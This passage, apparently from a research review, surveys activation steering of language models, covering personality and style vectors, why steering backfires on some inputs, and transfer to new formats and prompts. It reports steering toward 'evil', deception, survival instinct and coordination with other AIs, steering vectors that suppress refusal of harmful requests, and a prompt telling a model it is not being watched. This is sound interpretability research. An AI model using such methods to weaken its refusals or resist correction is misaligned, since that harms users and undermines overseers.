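The model was already calm and dependable, so steering could only make it less so. Self-interest hardly increased, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But safety training does not always prevent steering toward harmful traits, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still steer a fully trained chat model with a vector for "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people.

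Feng and colleagues also let the model choose steering strengths for each reply, from −2 to 2 on each personality dimension. In one scenario, an overworked food-truck owner is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered reply is polite and orderly, but the steered one begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about a broken generator. A judge preferred the steered replies overall in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. It preferred them on depth and relevance of information in only 48% to 61%, so the gain was mostly in how they portrayed the character.

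Some of these directions form very early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. These early vectors also steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour was only starting to work by the end of pretraining. They suggest that humour requires more skill with language.

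A persona can also change how a model treats false claims. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic, without examples of sycophancy. The best roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as CAA in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. In a small test of 16 facts, the sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors.

Other attempts to steer personality have worked less well. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five directions detected traits effectively, but their steering effects depended strongly on context and were hard to measure in open-ended writing. The directions were averages over many questionnaire items and characters, which may have made them less distinct.

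### Which styles steer well

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested whether steering fails when a persona requires knowledge. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed each one. Personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100, undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy 71.3, stock characters such as pirates 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4. The same model scored 89.1 on public figures when it was prompted to play them, so it had the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's disposition but does not retrieve the facts that make up an identity. A convincing Marie Curie has to mention radium in one answer and something else in the next, and adding the same vector at every token is poorly suited to producing that variation.

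Bas and Novak's most secure result is that public figures came last, which still held when they compared the best scores over a range of steering strengths. In that comparison, stock characters and formatting habits did better than personality traits, which reverses part of the ranking above. They steered only one layer, and the text was often poor, averaging 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question across all behaviours.

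Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences, most of which require no special knowledge. They made a persona vector for each preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then looked for the layer and steering strength that best expressed the preference while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

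| Result | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Among the ten best in both models | Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis |
| Among the ten worst in both models | Rhyme, screenplay, question-and-answer format, conditional expressions, third-person perspective, tweet style |
| Good in one model only | Emojis (Qwen), onomatopoeia (Llama) |

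Rhyme fits the idea that steering struggles when specific words have to appear in specific places. It requires no facts, but the model has to rhyme the ends of particular lines. Rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis also affect only parts of a text, yet steering worked well for them, perhaps because they can appear almost anywhere. Subbiah and colleagues point to another factor, the resemblance between the successful preferences and how language models usually write. Steering may work partly by strengthening existing tendencies.

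The two reasons for expecting style to be easy to steer are therefore only partly right. Steering works poorly for identities that depend on knowledge, but many styles that need no knowledge are also hard to steer. These studies also don't show that style is easier to steer than truth, because they don't measure both on a common scale. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector had a larger effect than many style vectors, although their prompts supplied all the relevant facts.

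### New tasks and several styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues computed and tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used the same vectors for 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, where a strong personal style may be less natural. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, which had failed on the short questions, became much stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a different judge and scale for the new tasks.

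They also steered towards two styles at once, using the short questions again so that a change of task would not affect the result. The table compares ways of combining the vectors. Trait scores are averages over the two styles, and both trait and coherence scores run from 0 to 100.

| How the vectors are combined | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
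| Remove their overlap, then add them | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Add each at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average them at their own best strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Combining vectors reduced trait expression by at least 15 points for every method, compared with using one vector at a time. With four vectors on the email and summary tasks, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all.

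Some of this trade-off follows from geometry. If n vectors of length one lie at right angles to one another, their sum has length √n. Adding four such style vectors at full strength therefore pushes the activation twice as far as adding one, which can make the text incoherent. Averaging the four pushes it only half as far as a single style would, but leaves each style at a quarter of its original strength. This fits the results of Subbiah and colleagues, who scaled vectors to equal length, averaged them, and found that adding more styles made the text more coherent but the styles weaker. A larger overall strength might restore the styles, but it would need retuning for each number of vectors.

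Feng and colleagues had more success with personality. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised a model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire they had adapted into everyday scenarios. However, their vector for "nervous" partly overlapped with the one for "careless", perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as distracted. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a wider disagreement among studies. Some report that personality vectors add up well when roughly at right angles, while another found that the Big Five directions depend on one another.

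### Can one vector carry an author's manner?

An author's style combines many habits, from word choice to the order of an argument, so Tran and colleagues compute a separate vector for each aspect, using the rewrites described above. According to GPT-4.1's ratings, the intended aspect changed more than any other in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites, but in only 50.5% of those for figurative language and 25.5% of those for structure.

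The aspect vectors from one author all pointed in broadly similar directions. After Tran and colleagues removed this shared component, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. A plain average therefore keeps what the aspects have in common but cancels much of what is specific to each. Their method, Aspect-Aware Activation Steering, instead gives more weight to large values that agree with the other aspects.

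The researchers compared these options on a development set of Reddit posts, using an automatic measure of similarity to the author's style. The weighted combination of four aspects scored 0.485 and their plain average 0.442. Figurative language alone scored 0.463, so averaging in the other three aspects made the result worse. Vocabulary alone scored only 0.310, even though its rewrites were the cleanest, so a clean contrast evidently doesn't guarantee an effective vector.

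The weighted combination is one vector at each layer, so a single vector can capture at least part of an author's style. How researchers build that vector matters more in some models than in others. On the Reddit test set with Llama 3.2 3B, the combination scored 0.676, while a direction computed from an author's text and neutral versions of it scored 0.552. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 0.678 and 0.655.

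On Reddit posts, human readers preferred the method to TinyStyler, a model trained for style transfer, in 114 of 185 judgements, with another 25 ties. They did not compare it with simpler steering vectors, so the evidence that combining aspects helps comes from automatic scores. As with Popp and colleagues' vectors, every contrast is between an author's text and a language model's, so the shared component may partly reflect the rewriting model's habits, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

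Strength also needs adjusting for each text. On the development set, similarity to the author peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and above that the rewritten text quickly lost its original meaning. Tran and colleagues therefore search, for each text, for the highest strength that doesn't make the output repeat itself or run on endlessly. This search adds several model runs per text.

### Finding style axes without labels

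All the methods so far require someone to name the style or supply examples of it. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, let the model's own variation suggest the styles:

1. Give the model one prompt and sample 30 different answers.
2. Average the activations over each answer in the second-to-last layer.
3. Use PCA to find the two directions along which these averages vary most.
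4. Steer the model both ways along each direction, and have a second language model name the main difference between the resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

In a test of the method, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched a control that someone had requested. The matching was fairly loose and would, for example, accept "snarkiness" as a match for "sarcasm". But applying PCA to numerical representations of the finished texts, instead of the model's activations, gave only 38.4% under the same rule. In a separate test, readers rated the steered texts as mostly or highly accurate illustrations of their labels 75.6% of the time.

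Like CCS, Mallavarapu and Gu's method keeps the question fixed so that the remaining differences stand out. CCS also assumes that truth reverses between two opposite answers, whereas Mallavarapu and Gu assume only that answers to the same prompt differ most in style. This assumption failed for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the directions matched a requested control and the main directions mostly reflected structure and formatting. CCS failed in a similar way on COPA, where the most prominent contrast was sentiment, not plausibility.

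Such mistakes are easier to catch with style. In both methods, the calculation doesn't determine which end of a direction is which. Mallavarapu and Gu have the labelling model judge which of the two steered texts is, for example, more formal, and a reader can check the answer by comparing the texts. With CCS, confirming which answers are true may require the labels that the method is meant to avoid. A style method can also use any direction that people find useful, while CCS has to find one particular property.

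In Mallavarapu and Gu's preliminary experiments, steering vectors from labelled contrasts had stronger effects than those from PCA, which needs no labels. They suggest using PCA to discover how a model's style varies, then collecting a few contrasting examples to steer the chosen style.

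## Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A vector can have a positive average effect even when it lowers the score for the target behaviour on many inputs. For example, if a vector raises the score by 2 on seven inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other three, the average change is (7 × 2 − 3 × 1)/10 = +1.1. A vector that raised all ten scores by 1.1 would have the same average and be far more dependable. Strengthening the first vector does not help the three inputs it made worse. If its effects grow in proportion to its strength, doubling the strength doubles the average change but also lowers those three scores by 2 instead of 1.

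### Propensity and steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured CAA's effect one input at a time. They used questions with two lettered options and defined a model's propensity for a behaviour as

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

y⁺ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and y⁻ is the other letter. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If only these two letters are counted, y⁺ has probability σ(m), so a propensity of 0 means 50% and a propensity of 2 means 88%.

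Steerability is the slope of propensity against strength. Tan and colleagues measured propensity at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. These strengths average zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

s = (1/7) Σ λ·m(λ)

where λ is the strength. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because adding the vector tends to move the model away from the target behaviour.

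Steering an anti-steerable input does not always change the model's answer. Lowering the propensity from 3 to 2 reduces the probability of the target answer from 95% to 88%, so the model still usually picks it. Raising the propensity from −1 to 1 increases that probability from 27% to 73% and changes the most likely answer. The slope also covers both adding and subtracting the vector, so a vector that works only when subtracted can still have positive steerability.

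### Results on 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which have 1,000 questions per behaviour. They computed each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested on the remaining 50%. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

Steerability varied widely across inputs in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The vector for accepting a neutral change to the model's goals worked well on most inputs. In datasets where the typical effect was small, the inputs often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one cluster's steerability below zero. One such dataset tests short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10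 now or $100 in a week.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. They counted an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at strength 1 lowered its propensity. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

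A badly chosen layer does not seem to cause these failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), by several of the same researchers, reports that steering failed on many behaviours at every layer and strength they tried.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts included extra instructions about the behaviour. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. But these correlations compare dataset averages. The amount of variation within each dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.47. None of these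 correlations shows whether steering failed on the same inputs in both models. Each dataset also combines a behaviour with one particular set of questions about it, so the results don't show whether the behaviour or the questions make steering hard.

### Bias towards answer tokens

Some failures depend on which token stands for the target answer. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the target was A as often as B and, where the options were Yes and No, Yes as often as No. The vectors still worked better when the target was one token rather than the other. Steering towards Yes was generally easier than towards No, while the favoured letter varied by dataset. It was B for a dataset about accepting neutral goal changes and A for one about whether the model knows it is a language model.

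Such a bias could create two clusters. Suppose that each unit of strength raises the target answer's propensity by b and A's logit relative to B's by c. Steerability is then b + c when A is the target and b − c when B is. With b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, half of the inputs have a steerability of +2 and the other half are anti-steerable at −1, although the average is +0.5. Balancing may fail to prevent this because it cancels the letters only at the layer where the researchers compute the vector. Later layers could still turn the vector into a preference for one letter.

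The usual correction for answer bias, which adds a constant to one letter's logit, doesn't help. It changes the propensity by the same amount at every steering strength, so it doesn't change the slope.

Token bias explains a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remains unexplained. The bias comes partly from the multiple-choice format, so some inputs that are anti-steerable in this test might respond normally if the model wrote a free answer, and the reverse could also happen.

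### Agreement among the pairs

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations used to compute each vector. A CAA vector is the average of the activation differences within pairs, so it should work best when those differences point the same way. They measured this directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the vector.

If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their average is only (1, 0), and the similarity is 0.32. Most of each difference cancels out in the average, so the resulting vector describes neither pair well.

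The lengths alone reveal this cancellation. If δᵢ is the i-th difference and θᵢ is its angle to the vector v, then

(1/n) Σ ‖δᵢ‖·cos θᵢ = ‖v‖

When the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine is therefore roughly the vector's length divided by the length of a typical difference. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the datasets where steering worked best, which implies an average cosine of around 0.5. In the datasets where it worked worst, a typical difference was more than four times as long as the vector, which implies an average cosine below 0.25. Even in the best datasets, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

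Across the 36 datasets, greater agreement among the pairs was associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The link with effect size may be partly because the vector is shorter when the pairs disagree, so a strength of 1 gives a weaker push. A weaker push would not by itself explain why some inputs move the wrong way.

A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failures either. In most datasets, vectors from 150 random pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which makes the match look slightly closer than it is.

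### Separation along the vector

Braun and colleagues' second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. They measure this with the discriminability index

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. In the earlier example with two long clouds of points, the averages are 2 apart and each standard deviation is 1, so d′ is 2. Datasets with a higher d′ were more steerable, and their d′ also tended to rise with directional agreement.

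In the datasets where steering worked poorly, the groups overlapped along the vector, but a trained classifier could find another direction that separated them almost completely. The thesis measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations that it used to train the classifiers, so the result does not show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and the mean difference misses them. Llama 2's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing the classifiers on new questions would show whether the directions they found also separate the groups there.

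### When agreement does not help

Directional agreement is less useful for choosing between prompts. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which combined up to three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Adding instructions or examples made the pairs' directions agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, ten pairs produced a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the full vector in most datasets. But no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest, and each left between 29% and 43% of inputs anti-steerable.

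A likely reason is the weakness of opposed system prompts mentioned earlier: the pairs can agree about the instruction rather than the behaviour.

The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual inputs, and negative for some pairs of prompt types. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on how the researcher built the vector.

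The thesis concludes that better training data cannot fix unreliable steering, because the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour. If different inputs need different shifts, no single vector will suit them all, and answer-token bias would be one example. This conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because all seven kinds of prompt used the same questions. Tan and colleagues don't rule out that some datasets were too small or of poor quality, and in Bodin and colleagues' refusal experiments the choice of dataset made a clear difference. Methods that choose among several directions, such as IDEEA, don't assume one shift for all inputs, but the thesis tests only CAA.

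### Which measure predicts best

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared four predictors of steerability on a wider range of models, six from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. For each dataset and layer, they computed a CAA vector and the predictors from half of the questions and measured steerability on the other half.

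Their main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The numerator of the SNR is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator sums the variance of the positive and negative activations over all dimensions, whereas d′ counts only the variance along the vector. In the two-cloud example, the SNR is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. The other predictors are directional agreement, manifold capacity (how few random dimensions keep the two groups separable) and intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many independent ways the pair differences vary).

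The table shows how each predictor correlates with steerability. The last two columns pool all six models and remove differences between datasets or between layers.

| Predictor | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
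| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor. It leads directional agreement in the table's Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, but directional agreement was slightly better by rank correlation in all six models. Both of these simple measures clearly beat the more elaborate ones.

To find out why separation predicts steerability, they generated artificial activations in which one known direction carried the contrast and many others added noise. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active noise features was only −0.33, and it was unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that a low SNR is a sign that the mean difference doesn't match the true direction well. But the artificial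 data contained a single true direction by design, so the experiment can't test the assumption that a real behaviour has one, which Braun doubts in the thesis.

### Sharp directions in the vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look instead at how the rest of the network responds to the vector. They define a behavioural loss, L(v) = −log p(target token), where p is the steered model's probability of starting its reply with a chosen token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. A small change u to the steering vector changes the loss by about

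L(v + u) − L(v) ≈ g·u + ½ uᵀHu

where g is the slope of the loss and H, which they call the steering Hessian, is its curvature. In a direction with high curvature (a sharp direction), a small push can have a large effect. The researchers argue that this effect varies erratically between inputs, because it depends on how later layers process each one.

To fix this, they use 12 prompts to estimate the 15 sharpest directions, then subtract the part of the CAA vector that lies along them. That part is only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector points in almost the same direction as the original.

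The tests covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models wrote full replies, the cleaned vector beat plain CAA in all 25 conditions. The largest gains were on refusal of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of them without steering, 36% to 44% with a CAA vector meant to increase refusal, and 88% to 98% with the cleaned vector. On sycophancy, cleaning mainly reduced the damage that CAA did to honesty.

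On three of the four tasks, CAA steered some models in the wrong direction, and reversing the vector's sign was not enough to fix this. The cleaned vector did better than the reversed one in 8 of 10 sycophancy conditions and in all 4 refusal conditions where CAA had backfired. Subtracting the cleaned vector also suppressed refusal more effectively than subtracting the CAA vector. These results fit the researchers' view that the sharp part is noise, which interferes with steering in either direction.

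The evidence that sharp directions cause anti-steering is weaker. Azizi and colleagues report that steering along the sharp part alone gave anti-steer rates of 53% to 100% over 36 conditions. They count an input as anti-steered if the steered model gives the opposite token a higher probability than the target token. An input can therefore count even if steering moved the model toward the target token, which makes these rates hard to compare with those of Tan and colleagues. A control vector built from random directions had rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, so a rate of 53% is not evidence that a direction is harmful. Removing the sharp part helped only in longer replies and barely changed the results at the first token, where the earlier studies measured anti-steerability.

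The CAA vectors may also have been unusually poor, since each came from only 20 pairs. Scoring adds further uncertainty, because keyword matching put Mistral's refusal rate without steering at 12%, while a language model judge put it at 52%.

Curvature seems to measure something different from separation, since the sharpest directions overlapped with the directions of greatest variance no more than two random sets of directions would. Azizi and colleagues trace steering failures to the model's later layers, while Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets were hard to steer in different models. Both could be right if models trained on similar text develop similar sharp directions, but none of these studies tests that. Nor does any of them compare curvature with SNR or directional agreement on the same inputs.

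### Checks before steering

The cheapest checks use activations that the researcher has already recorded to compute the vector:

1. Compare the vector's length with that of a typical pair difference, and compute d′ or SNR. In Braun's datasets, differences more than four times as long as the vector were a bad sign. That figure comes from one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, so it is safer to rank candidate datasets or layers within one model than to rely on a fixed cutoff.
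2. Measure the change in propensity on each held-out question, and report the share that moves the wrong way as well as the average. If the true share is one third, a test with 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and one with 500 questions about 4.
3. Split the results by answer token. If the vector works for A and fails for B, balancing the training pairs has not solved the problem.
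4. Run the same test with a random vector of the same length, to see how many inputs move the wrong way under any push.
5. For written replies, try removing the sharp directions. This takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU and adds no cost during generation. The number of directions needs testing too. On Llama sycophancy, removing 5 worked best and removing 25 made the results worse.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also recommends trying a vector in a small set of contexts first, since vectors that work there tend to work elsewhere.

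These checks leave much of the variation unexplained. Across all six models, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance between combinations of dataset and layer (48% to 67% for single models). These figures describe averages over a dataset. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether their measures predict which inputs within a dataset will fail. A held-out test can therefore estimate how often a vector will backfire on similar questions, but not whether it will backfire on a particular one.

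## Whether the effect carries over to new formats, prompts and models

Most tests of a steering vector use questions in the same format as the pairs that produced it. In practice, the vector would have to work in open conversation, on unfamiliar subjects, under system prompts its makers did not foresee, and sometimes after developers replace the model. A vector can keep its effect through one of these changes and lose it through another, so each change needs its own test.

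### From lettered options to written answers

CAA computes its vectors at the letters A and B, but most people who steer a model want to change what it writes. Panickssery and colleagues made most of their test questions open-ended by removing the options, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The hallucination and sycophancy vectors changed the written answers of Llama 2 7B Chat in the intended directions. The table gives the average ratings for the other five behaviours.

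| Behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Five of the seven vectors worked as intended both when added and when subtracted. The exceptions were coordination, whose rating rose whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, and refusal, whose rating stayed flat. Yet the refusal vector clearly worked on multiple-choice questions. In the 13B model, the refusing option had an average probability of 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.86 with it added.

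Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, retested three of the published vectors, using three newer language models as judges. The judges' scores agreed closely with human raters' scores on a sample of 180 answers (correlation 0.93). In the table, the multiple-choice column shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target letter relative to the other letter. The last column shows the change in the judges' median score, on a scale from 0 to 10.

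| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

Only two of the changes in written answers are clearly different from zero, those for hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model. The multiple-choice scores predicted neither well, because they were about as high for refusal as for hallucination and suggested the wrong direction of change for sycophancy.

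The researchers used larger multipliers for the written answers (up to 2) than for multiple choice (up to 1), so weak steering does not explain the result for refusal. One of the judges, GPT-5.1, recorded no change in refusal. Perhaps the model either refused a request firmly or answered it, with few borderline cases that the vector could change.

### Does the vector move the meaning or the letter?

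A vector can raise the probability of the target letter either by changing the model's judgement or by favouring the letter itself. To tell these apart, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. Their main dataset, NormBank, records whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

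They computed CAA vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector pointing from taboo to expected should raise C relative to A. If the labels are changed so that A stands for expected, a vector that changes the judgement should raise A, while one that favours the letter C should still raise C. The table gives the average effects over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effects of random vectors.

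| A, B and C stand for | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

If the two effects simply add up, averaging over all six arrangements separates them. Each answer appears with each letter equally often, so a preference for certain letters cancels out of the last column, leaving an average of 1.0 for meaning. A preference for certain answers likewise cancels out of the middle column, leaving 3.6 for letters. Their sum, 4.6, is close to the effect measured in the original format. By this estimate, only about a fifth of the effect was related to social norms.

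This is less surprising given how the researchers built the vectors. In their data, the answer "expected" always had the letter C, so the vectors could not separate the answer from its letter. Panickssery and colleagues had balanced the letters to avoid this problem. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters with the published hallucination and refusal vectors, the effect on multiple-choice questions was 94% to 110% of its original size. Those vectors evidently did not depend on a particular letter, though they still failed to change written refusals.

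Gao and colleagues then balanced their own vectors by averaging over all six arrangements. In three of the four models, the new vectors pushed more strongly towards the intended answer than towards the original letter. In the fourth, Mistral, they still pushed slightly more towards the letter. The effect in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, as expected if letters had produced most of it.

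The choice of layer mattered too. The main experiment steered about three quarters of the way through each model, where the vector mostly pushed the model towards an answer letter. Halfway through, the push towards the intended answer was larger than the push towards a letter. CAA's usual layer in Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 of 32, is earlier still.

Deleting the part of the vector that favours letters is not a substitute for balanced data. Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15% of the vector's squared length carried 96% of the letter effect, but removing it left the vector with almost no effect of either kind.

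They also tested a version of ITI on NormBank in the three models where it had a positive effect. The same averaging gives about 6.7 for letters and 0.6 for meaning. This is a reason for caution when computing ITI directions from lettered questions, but it does not apply directly to the original method, which uses full-sentence answers.

The balance between letters and meaning varied with the task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, letters dominated in three models and meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average push towards the intended answer was larger in every new arrangement. The researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers for that task, which may explain part of the difference.

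### Instructions for and against the behaviour

Tan and colleagues tested whether a CAA vector still works when the prompt encourages or discourages the behaviour. For example, they encouraged the belief that humans are not watching the model by adding "You believe you are not being watched by humans", and discouraged it by adding the opposite. They computed some vectors under an ordinary system prompt and tested them with one of these instructions in the user's message. They computed others under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and tested them with the opposite instruction in the user's message.

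Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt were mostly easy to steer with the new one. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still have been 1 if the new prompt had halved every effect. Steerability was lower on average with the new prompt, particularly in Qwen.

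To measure the loss, Tan and colleagues compared each vector with one computed under the new prompt:

relative steerability = s(old vector, new prompt) / s(new vector, new prompt)

A value of 1 means the old vector works as well as a new one. The value tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

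Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat under system prompts that asked for each behaviour or its opposite. The table shows how much of the effect can persist under these prompts, measured as the difference in the probability of the target answer between adding and subtracting the vector.

| Behaviour | No instruction | Instruction for | Instruction against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
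| Corrigibility | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Hallucination | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

On average, the vectors kept about 85% of their effect when the prompt asked for the opposite behaviour. The refusal vector had the least effect when the prompt asked for refusal, probably because the model already gave the refusing option a probability of 0.95. Written answers can be harder to change, as Herbster and colleagues found when a prompt told the model to conceal a failure.

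### One fixed strength under stress

A deployed system would probably use one steering strength for all prompts. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each method and model using ordinary prompts, and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts in several ways:

- A role prompt told the model that an AI governance body was checking whether steering vectors work.
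- A position prompt gave the model a rule to follow, such as always taking the side of humans.
- A format change replaced the options A and B with 1 and 2.
- An encoding change put the whole question into Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters, digits and symbols.

The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with CAA.

| Model | No steering, ordinary prompt | CAA, ordinary prompt | CAA, role | CAA, position | CAA, 1 and 2 | CAA, Base64 |
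|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

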